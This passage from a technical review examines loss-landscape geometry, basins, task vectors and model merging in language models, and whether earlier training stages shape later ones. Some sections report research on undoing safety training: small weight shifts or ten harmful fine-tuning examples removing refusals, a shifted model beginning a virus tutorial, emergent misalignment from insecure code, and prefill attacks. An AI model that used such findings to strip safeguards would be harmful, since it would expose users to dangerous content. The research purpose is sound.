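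The other tasks give weaker support. On QQP, the groups differed by only about one point on the rearranged questions (0.436 and 0.424). That gap was 2.4 times the standard deviation within the larger group, while the gap on ordinary questions was seven times. One basin may simply contain better models, which would explain the QQP result. On CoLA, 47 of the 48 models shared a basin. The remaining model matched the others on familiar sentences and had the best score on unfamiliar ones (0.576, against an average of 0.537), which is suggestive but comes from only one model.

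Juneja and colleagues also followed the QQP models through fine-tuning. Models near the boundary between the groups sometimes drifted into the larger one, while those near the center of either group moved further in. Juneja and colleagues describe the basins as trapping the runs. But the learning rate was falling toward zero for most of this time, and any model will change less and less under that schedule. They also observed this in only one uninterrupted stage of fine-tuning on one dataset.

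Fine-tuning runs don't form separate groups in every language model. RoBERTa has the same architecture as BERT but longer pretraining, and its MNLI runs formed no clear groups, although the barriers between them were of similar size. The groups also mostly disappeared in BERT when the researchers trained the new output layer alone before fine-tuning the rest, so some of the separation may have come from that layer's random initialization. SFT, DPO and RL normally keep the language model's existing output layer, which would remove this source of separation, but Kwok and colleagues' OLMo runs show that barriers can arise without a new output layer.

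Qin, Qian and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Mode Connectivity for Pre-trained Language Models*, found even less separation in T5, another early language model. They trained pairs of models on MNLI and on a reading-comprehension task, with the two models in a pair differing in data order, initialization or number of steps. With full fine-tuning, the models in each pair were generally well connected, and they stayed connected when each was trained on a different half of MNLI. When training updated only small added modules, starting those modules from different random weights led to a substantial drop in performance along the straight line between the two models, but a curved path again avoided the drop. Qin and colleagues compared far fewer runs than Juneja and colleagues did. If only 12 in 100 runs fall into a second basin, nearly 80% of random pairs will share a basin, so a few comparisons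 could easily miss the second one.

Juneja and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa may have shown no groups because it was pretrained for longer. Kwok and colleagues' results for MultiBERT suggest the opposite. Nobody seems to have a rule yet for predicting which pretrained models will fall into several basins during fine-tuning.

### Barriers and what a model relies on

The BERT models learned different rules by chance, but in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) deliberately trained networks to use different rules. They added a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, and the box's position indicated the correct label. A network trained on these images learns to look for the box, while a network trained on the originals has to recognize the object. To find out what a network relies on, they changed one feature of the images at a time, for instance by moving the box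 at random, and checked whether the loss rose. They call two networks mechanistically similar if the set of changes that don't raise the loss is the same for both.

The straight path between the two kinds of network had a loss barrier, and reordering the units did not remove it. Curved paths without a barrier were easy to find. Lubana and colleagues conclude more generally that if two networks are not linearly connected, even after allowing for symmetries, they must rely on different features.

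Two models can work differently even when there is no loss barrier between them. In the earlier linear example, there is no barrier between the weights (1,1) and (2,0), but only (1,1) uses the second input. So although a barrier can be evidence that two models work differently, finding none is not evidence that they work alike. In a safety check, a developer who finds no barrier between the models before and after fine-tuning cannot conclude that the fine-tuning changed nothing important.

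Lubana and colleagues apply their results to fine-tuning in two stages. If stage A taught a network to rely on the box, and stage B uses clean images, the network often stays connected to its starting point and may keep relying on the box. They report that ordinary fine-tuning can fail to remove this reliance. This is close to the effect this report asks about, since something learned in A affects behavior on inputs that B left out. But the effect doesn't require a basin wall. Clean images contain no box, so training on them does little to change the network's response to one, much as training a linear model on (1,1) doesn't change its weights along the direction (1,−1).

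They also devised a fine-tuning method that uses barriers to move a network toward a different mechanism, and it reduced reliance on the box more than several existing methods did. The geometry therefore seems useful for changing networks as well as describing them. However, the method changes how stage B works, so its success does not show that a barrier kept the network from changing mechanisms under ordinary fine-tuning.

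### The same fine-tuning from different checkpoints

Wen, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) showed in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* how much the starting checkpoint can matter in a large language model. They tested many pretraining checkpoints of Olmo 3 on short prompts where a superficial pattern suggests one answer and the task requires another. In one test, the worked examples are sums whose answers happen to be 1, 2, 3 and so on, but the correct answer to the next sum breaks the sequence. The 32-billion-parameter model got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens of pretraining, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ten common datasets were stable throughout pretraining.

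The effects of fine-tuning also varied between checkpoints. Wen and colleagues trained successive checkpoints on the same examples of insecure code. Earlier research had found that training on insecure code can cause emergent misalignment, in which a model also gives harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. The probability of a misaligned answer to such questions rose for some checkpoints and fell slightly for others, and the direction of the change switched repeatedly over the course of pretraining.

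They then chose two checkpoints, one from 4.5 trillion tokens that did consistently well on the short prompts and one from 4.9 trillion that did consistently badly. After identical training on mathematics, the earlier one scored 36.3% on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After identical general training, which included 1,000 safety examples, the earlier one was robust to 53% of attacks in which someone writes the beginning of a harmful answer for the model to continue, and the later one was robust to 21%. The earlier checkpoint also generalized better than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining.

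This is the kind of path dependence the strong claim is about, because it concerns what the model does on inputs unlike those in the later stage. The two checkpoints aren't quite a matched fork, since they had seen different amounts of text and Wen and colleagues picked them because they already differed on the short prompts. A developer who looked only at ordinary benchmarks would still have had little warning.

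Wen and colleagues did not measure barriers, but their findings are hard to explain with a simple account based on basins. If the model stayed in a single basin late in pretraining, as Frankle and colleagues' image networks did, then its generalization reversed and reversed back within that basin. If it instead moved from one basin to another within about 20 billion tokens, then the basins did not hold it for long. A model may be more likely to stay in one basin during fine-tuning, which normally uses a lower learning rate and far less data, but that would need separate evidence.

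Wen and colleagues also found that a single further update, even with a large learning rate, hardly changed a checkpoint's behavior on the short prompts, so the reversals were not just step-to-step noise. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but did not remove them. They think that general and superficial solutions compete for limited capacity, and that the most recent data may determine which prevails. In a small follow-up experiment, they continued pretraining one checkpoint on data selected to favor either the pattern or the real task, and the model's answers on the sums test settled in the direction the data favored.

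### The basin or the starting point?

These results don't establish that one stage shapes how a model generalizes from the next by affecting which basin the model is in. There is some evidence that earlier training affects a model's basin, and some that models in different basins generalize differently, but it comes mostly from different experiments. Juneja and colleagues' runs all had the same stage A, and their basins separated during stage B because of the random seed. If anything, this shows that a pretrained checkpoint can leave open which rule the model learns. Wen and colleagues varied the starting point and found large effects on generalization, but they did not measure basins.

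The tiny network from earlier shows why the inference can fail even when both statements are true. P and Q both output 1 on the input (1,1). Suppose stage B trains both on that input with a target of 2. In this network, gradient descent multiplies all four weights by the same factor at each step, so weights that start at zero stay there. P ends with u₁v₁ = 2 and Q with u₂v₂ = 2. On the new input (1,0), P's output rises from 1 to 2 while Q's stays at 0. B changed the two models differently even though they gave identical answers on its data beforehand, which can't happen with a linear model.

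The effect of stage B on each model depends on how much the model already relied on the first input, rather than on which basin stage A left it in. The barrier between P and Q was 0.125 before stage B, and afterward it is 0.5 on B's own loss. A third model, R, lies on the curve between them, with u₁v₁ = 0.8 and u₂v₂ = 0.2. The barrier between P and R is only about 0.001, so by any practical standard they share a basin. Stage B doubles both of R's products, which raises its output on (1,0) by 0.8, compared with 1 for P and 0 for Q. The response to B changes smoothly along the curve, and the barrier between two models grows with the difference in how much they relied on the first input.

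Stage A changed the gradients at the start of training on B, and so changed which other inputs an update on B would affect. This requires a nonlinear model but not a loss barrier. A barrier would matter only if training on B pushed the weights toward a different solution and they failed to reach it because the loss rises along the way.

A basin also belongs to a particular loss, and the loss changes when the next fine-tuning stage begins. A barrier in the loss on the first stage's data may not exist in the loss on the second's. Qin and colleagues mixed the weights of a T5 model fine-tuned on MNLI with those of one fine-tuned on a harder dataset for the same task. As the mix shifted from one model to the other, performance fell almost steadily on one dataset and rose almost steadily on the other, with no barrier in between. If someone fine-tunes a safety-trained model on medical questions,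 only barriers in the loss on the medical data could confine it, regardless of which barriers surrounded it during safety training.

None of these experiments shows that a basin entered in one stage limits what a later stage can teach. Neyshabur and colleagues provide the closest evidence on loss geometry, and Lubana and colleagues the closest on generalization, but the starting weights are enough to explain both results.

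An experiment could separate the two accounts by mixing the weights of Lu and colleagues' web and safety copies after SFT in about ten proportions, then giving every mixture the same DPO stage. If the starting point is what matters, the amount of refusal lost should change gradually with the mixing proportion. If a barrier in the DPO loss confines training, mixtures on either side of it should end up in two distinct groups, with a jump in the amount of refusal lost between them.

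## Capability basins in large language models

Measuring a barrier requires two trained models. Researchers can also study a basin with a single model, by measuring how far they can move its weights in some direction before it stops working. They usually plot benchmark scores instead of the loss, so a basin here means a region in which a model keeps its scores. The scores can stay flat across such a region even while the loss rises.

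### The safety basin

The idea goes back to *Navigating the Safety Landscape* (Peng, Chen and colleagues, 2024), which examined four released chat models with seven or eight billion weights. Peng and colleagues drew a random direction, scaled it in each layer to the size of that layer's weights, and moved the model along it by up to half that size either way. At each of 20 steps, they gave the model 80 harmful requests and searched its answers for refusal phrases. Small moves left the refusal rate unchanged, but beyond a certain distance it collapsed almost at once. They called the region where the rate held steady the safety basin, and found a wider one in a 13-billion-weight model than in the 7-billion-weight version of the same model. Scores on algebra, history and foreign policy questions changed more gradually than the refusal rate.

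Their sample outputs from Meta's LLaMA2-7B-chat illustrate what happens at the edge of a basin. With the weights moved by a quarter of their size in one direction, the model still solved a budgeting problem, but it also began a tutorial on spreading computer viruses. With the weights moved the same distance in the opposite direction, it refused to help with viruses but gave a confused answer to the budgeting problem. At twice the distance, it produced gibberish in both directions.

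Peng and colleagues also fine-tuned the model on harmful examples and found that successive checkpoints moved out of the basin. Ten examples were enough to remove most refusals. When they mixed 100 safe examples with 100 harmful ones, the model stayed safe. They describe this as staying inside the basin, but that explains little, because the basin is defined as the region where the model is safe. They had to plot these checkpoints along the line from the first weights to the last, because a random direction is nearly at right angles to the path that training takes. Plots along random directions are therefore of limited use for studying fine-tuning.

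### Random, worst-case and fine-tuning directions

Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) extended the method to other abilities in *Understanding Pre-training and Fine-tuning from Loss Landscape Perspective*, which they presented at ICLR 2026 as *Exploring the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*. They chose a direction d, set the weights to θ + αd, scored the resulting model on benchmarks for several abilities, and repeated this with larger values of α. A plot of each score against α shows where that ability collapses.

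The result depends on the direction d. A random direction gives the "most-case landscape", so called because the landscape is much the same along most directions in such a large space. Along these directions, the scores stay almost level and then fall steeply. The level part is wider in larger models. As the moves get larger, models lose safety, mathematics and coding before basic language ability.

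Chen and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a broad basin and that later fine-tuning creates narrower ones within it. But they drew these plots from finished chat models. The plots show which abilities are more fragile, and the link to particular stages is an inference. Mathematics might instead fail early because errors accumulate over many steps. If noise lowers the chance of getting each step right from 99% to 95%, accuracy on a one-step question barely changes, but success on a 20-step calculation falls from 82% to 36%. That would happen even if the model had learned all its mathematics in pretraining.

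The worst-case direction is the one along which performance falls fastest. Finding it requires optimization, because random sampling will almost never hit it. The basin is narrow in this direction, and the model's abilities collapse after a very small change to its weights.

The third kind of direction runs from the original weights toward the fine-tuned ones. Chen and colleagues compared fine-tuning on data similar to what the model had already learned from, on Alpaca (a general collection of instructions and responses), and on harmful examples. The harmful run moved in nearly the worst-case direction and quickly destroyed abilities. They use the run on similar data to represent benign fine-tuning, which they argue should preserve earlier abilities as long as the weights stay in the basin.

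In that argument, "benign" means close to the original data, whereas most people would use it for any data without harmful content. Alpaca is benign in the everyday sense but not clearly in the narrower one, and the same is true of much other fine-tuning data, such as medical notes or a company's support tickets. Fine-tuning on data close to the original may also be harmless because the model already fits that data. The gradients are then small and tend to reinforce what the model already does, so the model would probably keep its abilities with or without a basin.

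### Why a wide basin can coexist with a cliff

Chen and colleagues report a basin radius of about 251, measured as the Euclidean distance between two sets of weights. The harmful run moved the weights by 0.071, less than a three-thousandth of that radius. The base model, which had none of the chat model's fine-tuning, is only 26 away. The basin's nominal radius therefore includes both the base model and the one that harmful data damaged.

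A formula for small moves helps to explain this. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, approximate the rise in the old loss after a move Δ as

½ · ‖Δ‖² · κ(Δ)

where ‖Δ‖ is the distance moved and κ(Δ) is the curvature of the old loss in that direction. The formula assumes that the model starts near a minimum of the old loss, so that the slope there is close to zero. For a random direction, the expected curvature is the average over all directions. For the worst direction, it is the maximum.

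Suppose a model has a million weights and the loss is curved in only one direction, with curvature 1,000. The average curvature over all directions is 0.001, so a random move of length 1 raises the loss by about 0.0005. A move of length 0.001 along the steep direction raises it by the same amount. A plot of the loss along a random direction would therefore show a basin a thousand times as wide as the one that matters when training moves the weights along the steep direction.

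The same geometry applies to Chen and colleagues' figures. A random move of length r covers only about r/√d along any direction fixed in advance, where d is now the number of weights. For seven billion weights, √d is about 84,000, so a random move of length 251 covers about 0.003 along the direction of the harmful run. The harmful run moved the weights 0.071, about 24 times as far. Adding random noise up to the edge of the basin therefore barely tested that direction.

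Chen and colleagues support the random-direction result with a statistical test on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B. They find with 99% confidence that more than 90% of directions are flat at σ = 0.01, where σ is the standard deviation of the noise. As few as 44 random draws can be enough to support such a claim, because if a tenth of all directions were steep, all 44 would be flat less than 1% of the time. But the test doesn't cover gradients, which are not random directions. If σ means the noise on each weight, a typical move would be about 840 long, more than three times the radius of 251, so the two figures presumably use different scales.

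*AsFT* (2025) reports the same unevenness for safety. It compares the direction from an unaligned model to its aligned version with the direction that harmful fine-tuning takes. The model stays safe over a wide range along the first direction but loses its safety rapidly along the second, so a single radius can't describe the basin.

### What basin size guarantees

Chen and colleagues also prove a bound on how much damage any fine-tuning can do, even on harmful data. Suppose we add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every weight, repeat this many times, and average the scores of the resulting noisy models. In a wide basin, this average stays high even for fairly large σ. Now suppose we fine-tune the model and do the same around its new weights. If fine-tuning moved the weights by much less than σ, the two distributions of noisy models overlap almost completely, so their average scores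 must be close, whatever the fine-tuning data were.

For a move of one tenth of σ, the clouds overlap by 96%, and the averages can differ by at most 4 points out of 100. The overlap falls to 62% at a distance of σ and 13% at 3σ, so the guarantee is of little use beyond a few σ. The cloud's radius is σ√d, so billions of weights make it enormous, but they don't extend the guarantee, which depends only on σ. For seven billion weights, a radius of 251 corresponds to a σ of about 0.003, so the guarantee covers a move of only about 0.01, and the harmful run went seven times as far.

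Another limitation is that the guarantee covers an average over noisy versions of the fine-tuned model, so the fine-tuned model itself could still do badly. Extending the guarantee to that model requires assuming that it behaves like the noisy versions, which may not hold when someone has optimized the weights to produce harmful answers.

Since a larger σ gives a larger guarantee, Chen and colleagues propose training with Gaussian noise to widen the basin. Each update uses the gradient at a randomly shifted copy of the weights, so training favours weights that still perform well when shifted. For small noise, this amounts to adding a penalty of σ²/2 times the total curvature over all directions. The basin would have to be about seven times as wide for the guarantee to cover the harmful run, and wider still for a longer run or a higher learning rate.

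A penalty on total curvature could in principle flatten many harmless directions and leave the dangerous ones steep. Watts and colleagues tested for this using a related method, sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which computes each gradient after a small step in the direction that raises the loss. They pretrained 60-million-weight models with and without SAM, then fine-tuned them on computer code. SAM lowered the curvature in the direction that fine-tuning took. When both had learned the code equally well, the pretraining loss had risen by 0.1 with SAM and by 0.5 without. So flattening during one stage can reduce curvature in the directions that matter in the next, at least in small models trained on ordinary data rather than data chosen to do damage.

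### How flat the floor is

The flat floor also depends on how researchers score the model. Chen and colleagues find it when they mark answers right or wrong, but not when they measure likelihood, the probability the model gives to the correct text. The threshold effect described earlier for refusal rates explains the difference. An answer counts as right until it loses its whole margin over the alternatives, but its likelihood falls as that margin shrinks. Right-or-wrong scoring may therefore hide a steady decline. Two models in the same capability basin are interchangeable only on the score used to define the basin.

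Other measurements also suggest that the basin's floor slopes. *Aligned but Fragile* (2026) found that weight noise and quantization (storing the weights with less precision) both made attacks succeed more often on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, one of the four models in which Peng and colleagues had found a safety basin. Stronger disturbances generally did more harm. Peng and colleagues also found that prompts written to get around a model's refusals were very sensitive to small weight changes, and that some slightly shifted models resisted these prompts better than the original did. This evidence is weak because they had only six such prompts for LLaMA2. Still, models may tolerate larger weight changes when tested with plain harmful requests than with adversarial ones, and the floor may look flat partly because plain requests are an easy test.

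Researchers also disagree about whether basins widen as training goes on. Chen and colleagues report that they do. Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, found the opposite in models with 15 to 90 million weights, pretrained on 4 to 128 billion tokens. Both a fixed amount of weight noise and fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate did more damage the longer a model had been pretrained.

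Differences in scoring could explain part of the conflict. Springer and colleagues measured perplexity, which is based on likelihood and can register declines that a right-or-wrong test misses. A model trained for longer might favor right answers by a larger margin and so pass a right-or-wrong test under more noise, even as the likelihood it assigns to text falls faster. Model size could matter too. When Springer and colleagues fine-tuned released checkpoints, a one-billion-weight model did worse after pretraining on 3 trillion tokens than on 2.3 trillion, but they saw no such decline in a seven-billion-weight model over the same range.

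### Whether a basin constrains the next stage

The next stage can move the weights out of a region where the score for an earlier ability is flat, because training follows the loss on that stage's own data. If that loss falls toward the edge of the safety basin, training will cross the edge, as Peng and colleagues saw with harmful examples. Measuring the basin shows how far the weights can move in certain directions before the model loses the earlier ability, but not where the next stage will move them.

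A fine-tuning stage that starts out harmless may later damage safety. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues that even if the first updates avoid the directions that safety depends on, the curvature of the new loss can bend the path into them. Under its assumptions, displacement in those directions grows with the square of training time, and damage grows with the square of displacement. Damage therefore grows with the fourth power of training time, so a run twice as long does sixteen times the damage. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) adds that benign fine-tuning changes the curvature and concentrates it in the model's late layers. A basin that a developer measured at the handoff may therefore change shape during later fine-tuning.

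Chen and colleagues mainly show that small or poorly aimed changes to a model's weights do little harm to its scores on tasks graded right or wrong. This helps explain why people can fine-tune large models without wrecking them. But they ran no matched fork, so their results can't show path dependence.

Watts and colleagues come closer to such a fork. They took one checkpoint of OLMo-2-1B and midtrained two copies on the same 50 billion tokens, one with the standard optimizer and one with SAM. Before fine-tuning, the copies scored 43.2 and 42.9 on a set of general benchmarks. After fine-tuning on MetaMath, a set of mathematics problems, the SAM copy lost 31% less of its benchmark performance than the other copy. It also lost 22% less after a second mathematics dataset and 35% less after general instruction data, but did no better after training on music. All the fine-tuning was supervised,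 with settings chosen so that both copies fitted the new data equally well.

This is path dependence in retention, plausibly caused by the shape of the loss around the checkpoint. The SAM copy scored slightly worse before the next stage of training, so a developer choosing by scores alone would have picked the other copy. But the benchmarks tested abilities the copies already had, so the result doesn't show whether the earlier stage affects how a model generalizes from later ones.

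## Task vectors and model merging: do training stages add up?

Take a model's weights at the end of a training stage and subtract its weights at the start. Researchers call the result a task vector:

τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_start

A task vector, τ, contains one number for each weight in the model. Adding τ to the starting weights reproduces the fine-tuned model exactly. Researchers also add it to other checkpoints, subtract it, and combine it with task vectors from other stages. If every stage produced the same task vector whatever came before it, the order of the stages wouldn't affect the final weights. Researchers can therefore use task vectors to measure how much one stage changes the next.

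### Averaging, adding and subtracting

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned copies of one pretrained image model with different settings, such as the learning rate, and averaged their weights instead of keeping only the best copy. Since all the copies started from the same weights θ₀, this amounts to adding the average of their task vectors to θ₀. For a large image classifier, the average scored 90.94% on ImageNet, compared with 90.78% for the best single copy. In a test with 72 copies of a smaller model, CLIP, the gain was larger on five sets of unusual images (from 47.8% to 50.8%) than on ImageNet (from 80.4% to 81.0%). Wortsman and colleagues left some copies out of these averages. They added one copy at a time and kept it only if accuracy on held-out images did not fall, partly because a copy trained with a high learning rate might lie in a different basin.

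Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022), in *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, combined vectors from different tasks by computing θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂), with the scale λ chosen on held-out data. With two image tasks, the combined model kept on average 98.9% of the separate specialists' accuracy. With eight tasks, it kept 91.2%. They also fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, an early language model, on toxic comments and subtracted the resulting vector from the original model. This cut the share of toxic outputs from 4.8% to 0.8%, while perplexity on ordinary text rose only from 16.4 to 16.9. Subtracting a random vector of the same size changed neither figure. Researchers have since used the same arithmetic to restore refusals, as a later section describes.

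### Why a shared parent helps

Adding two models' weights makes sense only if each weight has a similar function in both. Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) note in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* that models from different bases need their neurons aligned before merging, which means reordering them as described earlier. Copies of the same base model start with their neurons in the same order.

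How long the copies train apart also matters. In *DiLoCo*, Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023) trained eight copies of a 150-million-weight language model on different kinds of text for 500 steps, combined their updates into one model, and repeated this 128 times. The final perplexity was 15.02, against 15.30 for ordinary training with the same compute and amount of data. Results got slightly worse when the copies trained apart for longer. The method also worked from random weights, although Frankle and colleagues' image networks ended in different basins when copied that early. This is probably because Douillard and colleagues combined their copies every 500 steps.

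Models fine-tuned from the same parent on different tasks are not always linearly connected. Qin and colleagues found no linear connection between such T5 models, although further pretraining brought the good regions for those tasks closer together.

Ortiz-Jimenez, Favero and Frossard (2023), in *Task Arithmetic in the Tangent Space*, identify the property that addition requires, which they call weight disentanglement. A model is disentangled for tasks A and B if adding τ_A changes its outputs only on A's inputs, and adding τ_B changes them only on B's. For a classifier with both vectors at full strength, they measure the error as

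ξ = share of A's inputs where f(x; θ₀ + τ_A) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B) + share of B's inputs where f(x; θ₀ + τ_B) ≠ f(x; θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B)

where f is the predicted label. The error is zero if neither vector disturbs what the other one taught.

Lazy training only partly explains why adding task vectors works. In a linearized model, output changes add up when weight changes do, but Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues found that addition in CLIP also relied on nonlinear effects. Adding eight task vectors raised average accuracy from 48.4% to 71.4% in the real network, but only to 57.1% in its linear approximation. The disentanglement error was small near the pretrained weights and grew when they scaled the vectors up. Randomly initialized networks lacked disentanglement, so it seems to come from pretraining. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) links disentanglement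 to weight vectors at right angles to one another, and reports that encouraging such angles improves several merging methods.

### A test for stages in sequence

These experiments train specialists in parallel, whereas developers usually run one stage after another. Comparing the two gives a test of path dependence. It takes three runs: A alone from θ₀, B alone from θ₀, and A followed by B, which ends at θ_AB. The interaction is

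θ_AB − (θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B)

In the sequential run, B starts from θ₀ + τ_A, so the interaction equals B's update after A minus B's update without A. It is zero if A had no effect on B's update.

In the linear model with two weights, let θ₀ be (0,0). Stage A has the input (1,0) with target 2, so τ_A = (2,0). Stage B has the input (1,1) with target 2, so τ_B = (1,1). The sum is (3,1), which outputs 4 on B's input, twice the target. Training on A and then B ends at (2,0), because after stage A the model already outputs 2 on B's input, so stage B doesn't change the weights. The interaction is (2,0) − (3,1) = (−1,−1).

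For any linear model that trains until it fits B, the projection formula gives an interaction of −X⁺Xτ_A, where X is the matrix of B's inputs. This is the part of A's update that lies in the span of B's inputs, with the sign reversed. A large interaction can therefore mean only that the two stages taught overlapping material. The interaction in a linear model is zero if the checkpoints with and without A give the same outputs on B's inputs, as a matched fork requires.

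A can affect the final model's behavior even when the interaction is zero. If τ_A is (1,−1) instead, the sum and the sequence both give (2,0), and the resulting model still answers the input (1,−1) differently from a model trained only on B.

In a nonlinear network, A can also change the effect of an identical update. Suppose a model computes u·v·x and starts with u = v = 1. Stage A raises u to 2 and stage B raises v to 2, in either order. On the input x = 1, B raises the output from 1 to 2 without A, but from 2 to 4 after A. The weight changes add exactly, yet A doubles the effect of B. We therefore need to compare the behavior of θ_AB and θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B, including on inputs that neither stage covered, as well as their weights.

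Two runs of B from the same checkpoint will also produce different task vectors if the examples are shuffled differently. An interaction is evidence of path dependence only if it is clearly larger than this chance difference.

In the original example, training on B before A ends at (2,1), compared with (2,0) for A before B and (3,1) for the sum. Only (2,0) fits both stages; (2,1), for example, outputs 3 on B's input.

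Order also matters for language models. *SRFT* (2025) reports that SFT followed by RL works better for reasoning than RL followed by SFT. *Understanding the Synergy between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training* (2026) attributes order effects partly to RL training on the model's own responses, so an earlier stage can affect the data RL uses. It also reports that RL can make a model much stronger but cause subsequent distillation (training on a teacher model's predictions) to damage it.

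*Decouple before Integration* (2026) trained a seven-billion-weight math model with SFT and, separately, with RL, using the same starting weights and data. These are two of the three runs needed for the additivity test, and the third is RL from the SFT checkpoint. According to the paper, the two vectors are difficult to combine directly, so simple addition is probably a poor approximation for these stages.

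Task vectors from sequential training can be similar even when the stages' own updates are not, because a vector measured from the original weights contains all the earlier updates. If ten stages made equally large updates at right angles to each other, the vectors measured after the ninth and tenth would still have a cosine similarity of 0.95. This makes two findings that look relevant to the test easy to misread. *MagMax* (2024), which measures every vector from the original weights, found that fine-tuning on tasks in sequence gives more consistent update directions than fine-tuning on each one separately. *Weight Weaving* (2025) likewise found high similarity between task vectors from sequential training on ten groups of images, and low similarity when each run began from the pretrained model. To isolate a stage's own update, we have to subtract the checkpoint immediately before it.

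### Moving an update to another checkpoint

A developer can take the task vector from fine-tuning an older checkpoint and add it to a newer one, instead of running B again after A. Lin, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2025) did this with two versions of Meta's eight-billion-weight Llama model in *Efficient Model Development through Fine-tuning Transfer*. They subtracted the Llama 3.0 base model from its instruction-tuned version and added the difference to the Llama 3.1 base model. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, the score rose from 36.4% to 83.3%, slightly above the 80.5% of Meta's own instruction-tuned 3.1 model. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it rose from 19.3% to only 29.9%, compared with 50.3% for Meta's model. But Meta's two fine-tuning procedures may have differed, so we can't tell from this gap how much was lost in the transfer.

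Their experiment with OLMo 2 7B controls for that. They fine-tuned five checkpoints on the same mathematics data, three from pretraining and two from midtraining, and added each task vector to the other checkpoints. This amounts to an additivity test where A is the training between two checkpoints and B is the mathematics stage. Adding the older checkpoint's vector to the newer checkpoint gives θ₀ + τ_A + τ_B, and fine-tuning the newer checkpoint gives θ_AB. The scores are accuracies on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems.

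| Training between the two checkpoints (A) | After A | A plus the older checkpoint's update | A followed by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, steps 300,000 to 929,000 | 24.4 | 32.0 | 60.4 |
| Pretraining, steps 600,000 to 929,000 | 24.4 | 39.8 | 60.4 |
| Pretraining from step 600,000, then all of midtraining | 65.5 | 17.3 | 75.5 |
| All of midtraining | 65.5 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Second half of midtraining | 65.5 | 77.1 | 75.5 |

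The update transferred fully across the second half of midtraining but gave only about half the usual gain across all of midtraining. When A also included the last third of pretraining, adding the older update was far worse than adding nothing. Lin and colleagues conclude that transfer works best between checkpoints that are close together in a linearly connected region.

Overlap between the stages could also explain much of this. The midtraining data included material chosen to improve the model's performance in science and mathematics, and midtraining raised GSM8K accuracy from 24.4% to 65.5% before any fine-tuning. An update computed for a model that was bad at mathematics may overshoot in one that is already good at it, as (3,1) overshot B's target in the linear example. But overlap can't be the whole explanation, because even within pretraining, where accuracy was still low, the transferred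 update gave less than half the gain.

Further training removed most of these differences. After Lin and colleagues added the update from the earliest pretraining checkpoint to the final midtrained model, its accuracy fell to 19.6%. The same mathematics fine-tuning then raised it to 78.6%, close to the 78.8% reached with the update from the end of pretraining. Fine-tuning the midtrained model directly gave 75.5%.

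They tested generalization in one case. They took the update from the middle of midtraining, added it to the final checkpoint, and then fine-tuned the result. On three sets of questions outside the fine-tuning data, this model scored within about two points of one fine-tuned in the ordinary way. We shouldn't expect a large difference when the added update comes from the same data as the fine-tuning, so a different kind of stage A would be a harder test.

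### Updates that depend on the model's own earlier layers

Even when a whole update transfers badly, part of it may still work in another model. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) split models at about 60% of their depth and combined the early layers of one with the late layers of another. Each pair of a base model and its fine-tuned version gives four combinations. Zhou measured how strongly each combination favored the fine-tuned model's chosen token over an alternative, in logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Let Δ_base be the change in this preference from swapping in the fine-tuned late layers on top of the base model's early layers, and Δ_own the change from the same swap on top of the fine-tuned early layers. Δ_own − Δ_base measures how much the effect of the late layers' update depends on the early layers' update.

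This difference varied widely between models. In five pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, the instruction-tuned model's late layers added an average of 0.76 logits on top of the base model's early layers and 2.44 on top of their own. But in OpenMath2, a mathematics model fine-tuned from Llama-3.1-8B, the late layers added about as much on top of the base model's early layers (3.43 logits) as on top of their own (3.28) on mathematics prompts.

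Zhou also ran a controlled comparison of two LoRA fine-tunes that learned identical answers in four formats. One received ordinary instructions, such as a request for JSON, and the other received made-up codes for the same formats. Both followed the requested format at least 99.8% of the time. Learning the codes made the late layers depend more on the fine-tuned early layers than learning the ordinary instructions did, by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. But in Llama, the late layers worked worse on top of their own early layers in all three runs with ordinary instructions and in two of the three with codes.

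A plausible explanation is that the base model's early layers already represent what "JSON" means but don't represent the codes, so they can't pass on which format to use to the late layers. This dependence is between parts of a single update, not between two training stages. Still, it shows that two models can learn the same answers but differ in how well their late-layer changes work with another model's early layers. A later stage that altered the early layers might therefore disrupt one model more than the other, but Zhou did not train the models further to test this.

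### When merging fails

Models fine-tuned from the same base model can still perform very badly when merged. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026) tested 22 merges in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*. Seven scored far below the base model, and the other fifteen scored close to it or better. Two specialist versions of Qwen2.5-7B, one for mathematics and one for code, scored 84.4% and 81.8% on GSM8K, but their merge scored 22.0%.

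The size of the updates predicted collapse well. Lee and colleagues calculated a score that rises with the variance of the task vectors across specialists. Every merge that exceeded their threshold collapsed, but so did two that stayed below it. In a controlled test, they trained one copy of a 1.5-billion-weight model on Japanese text and another on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the copies merged without harm. Training on up to a billion more tokens at five times the learning rate improved each specialist on its own text, but their merge then scored 20.3 points below the base model. We therefore can't tell from a specialist's good performance on its own task whether it will merge well.

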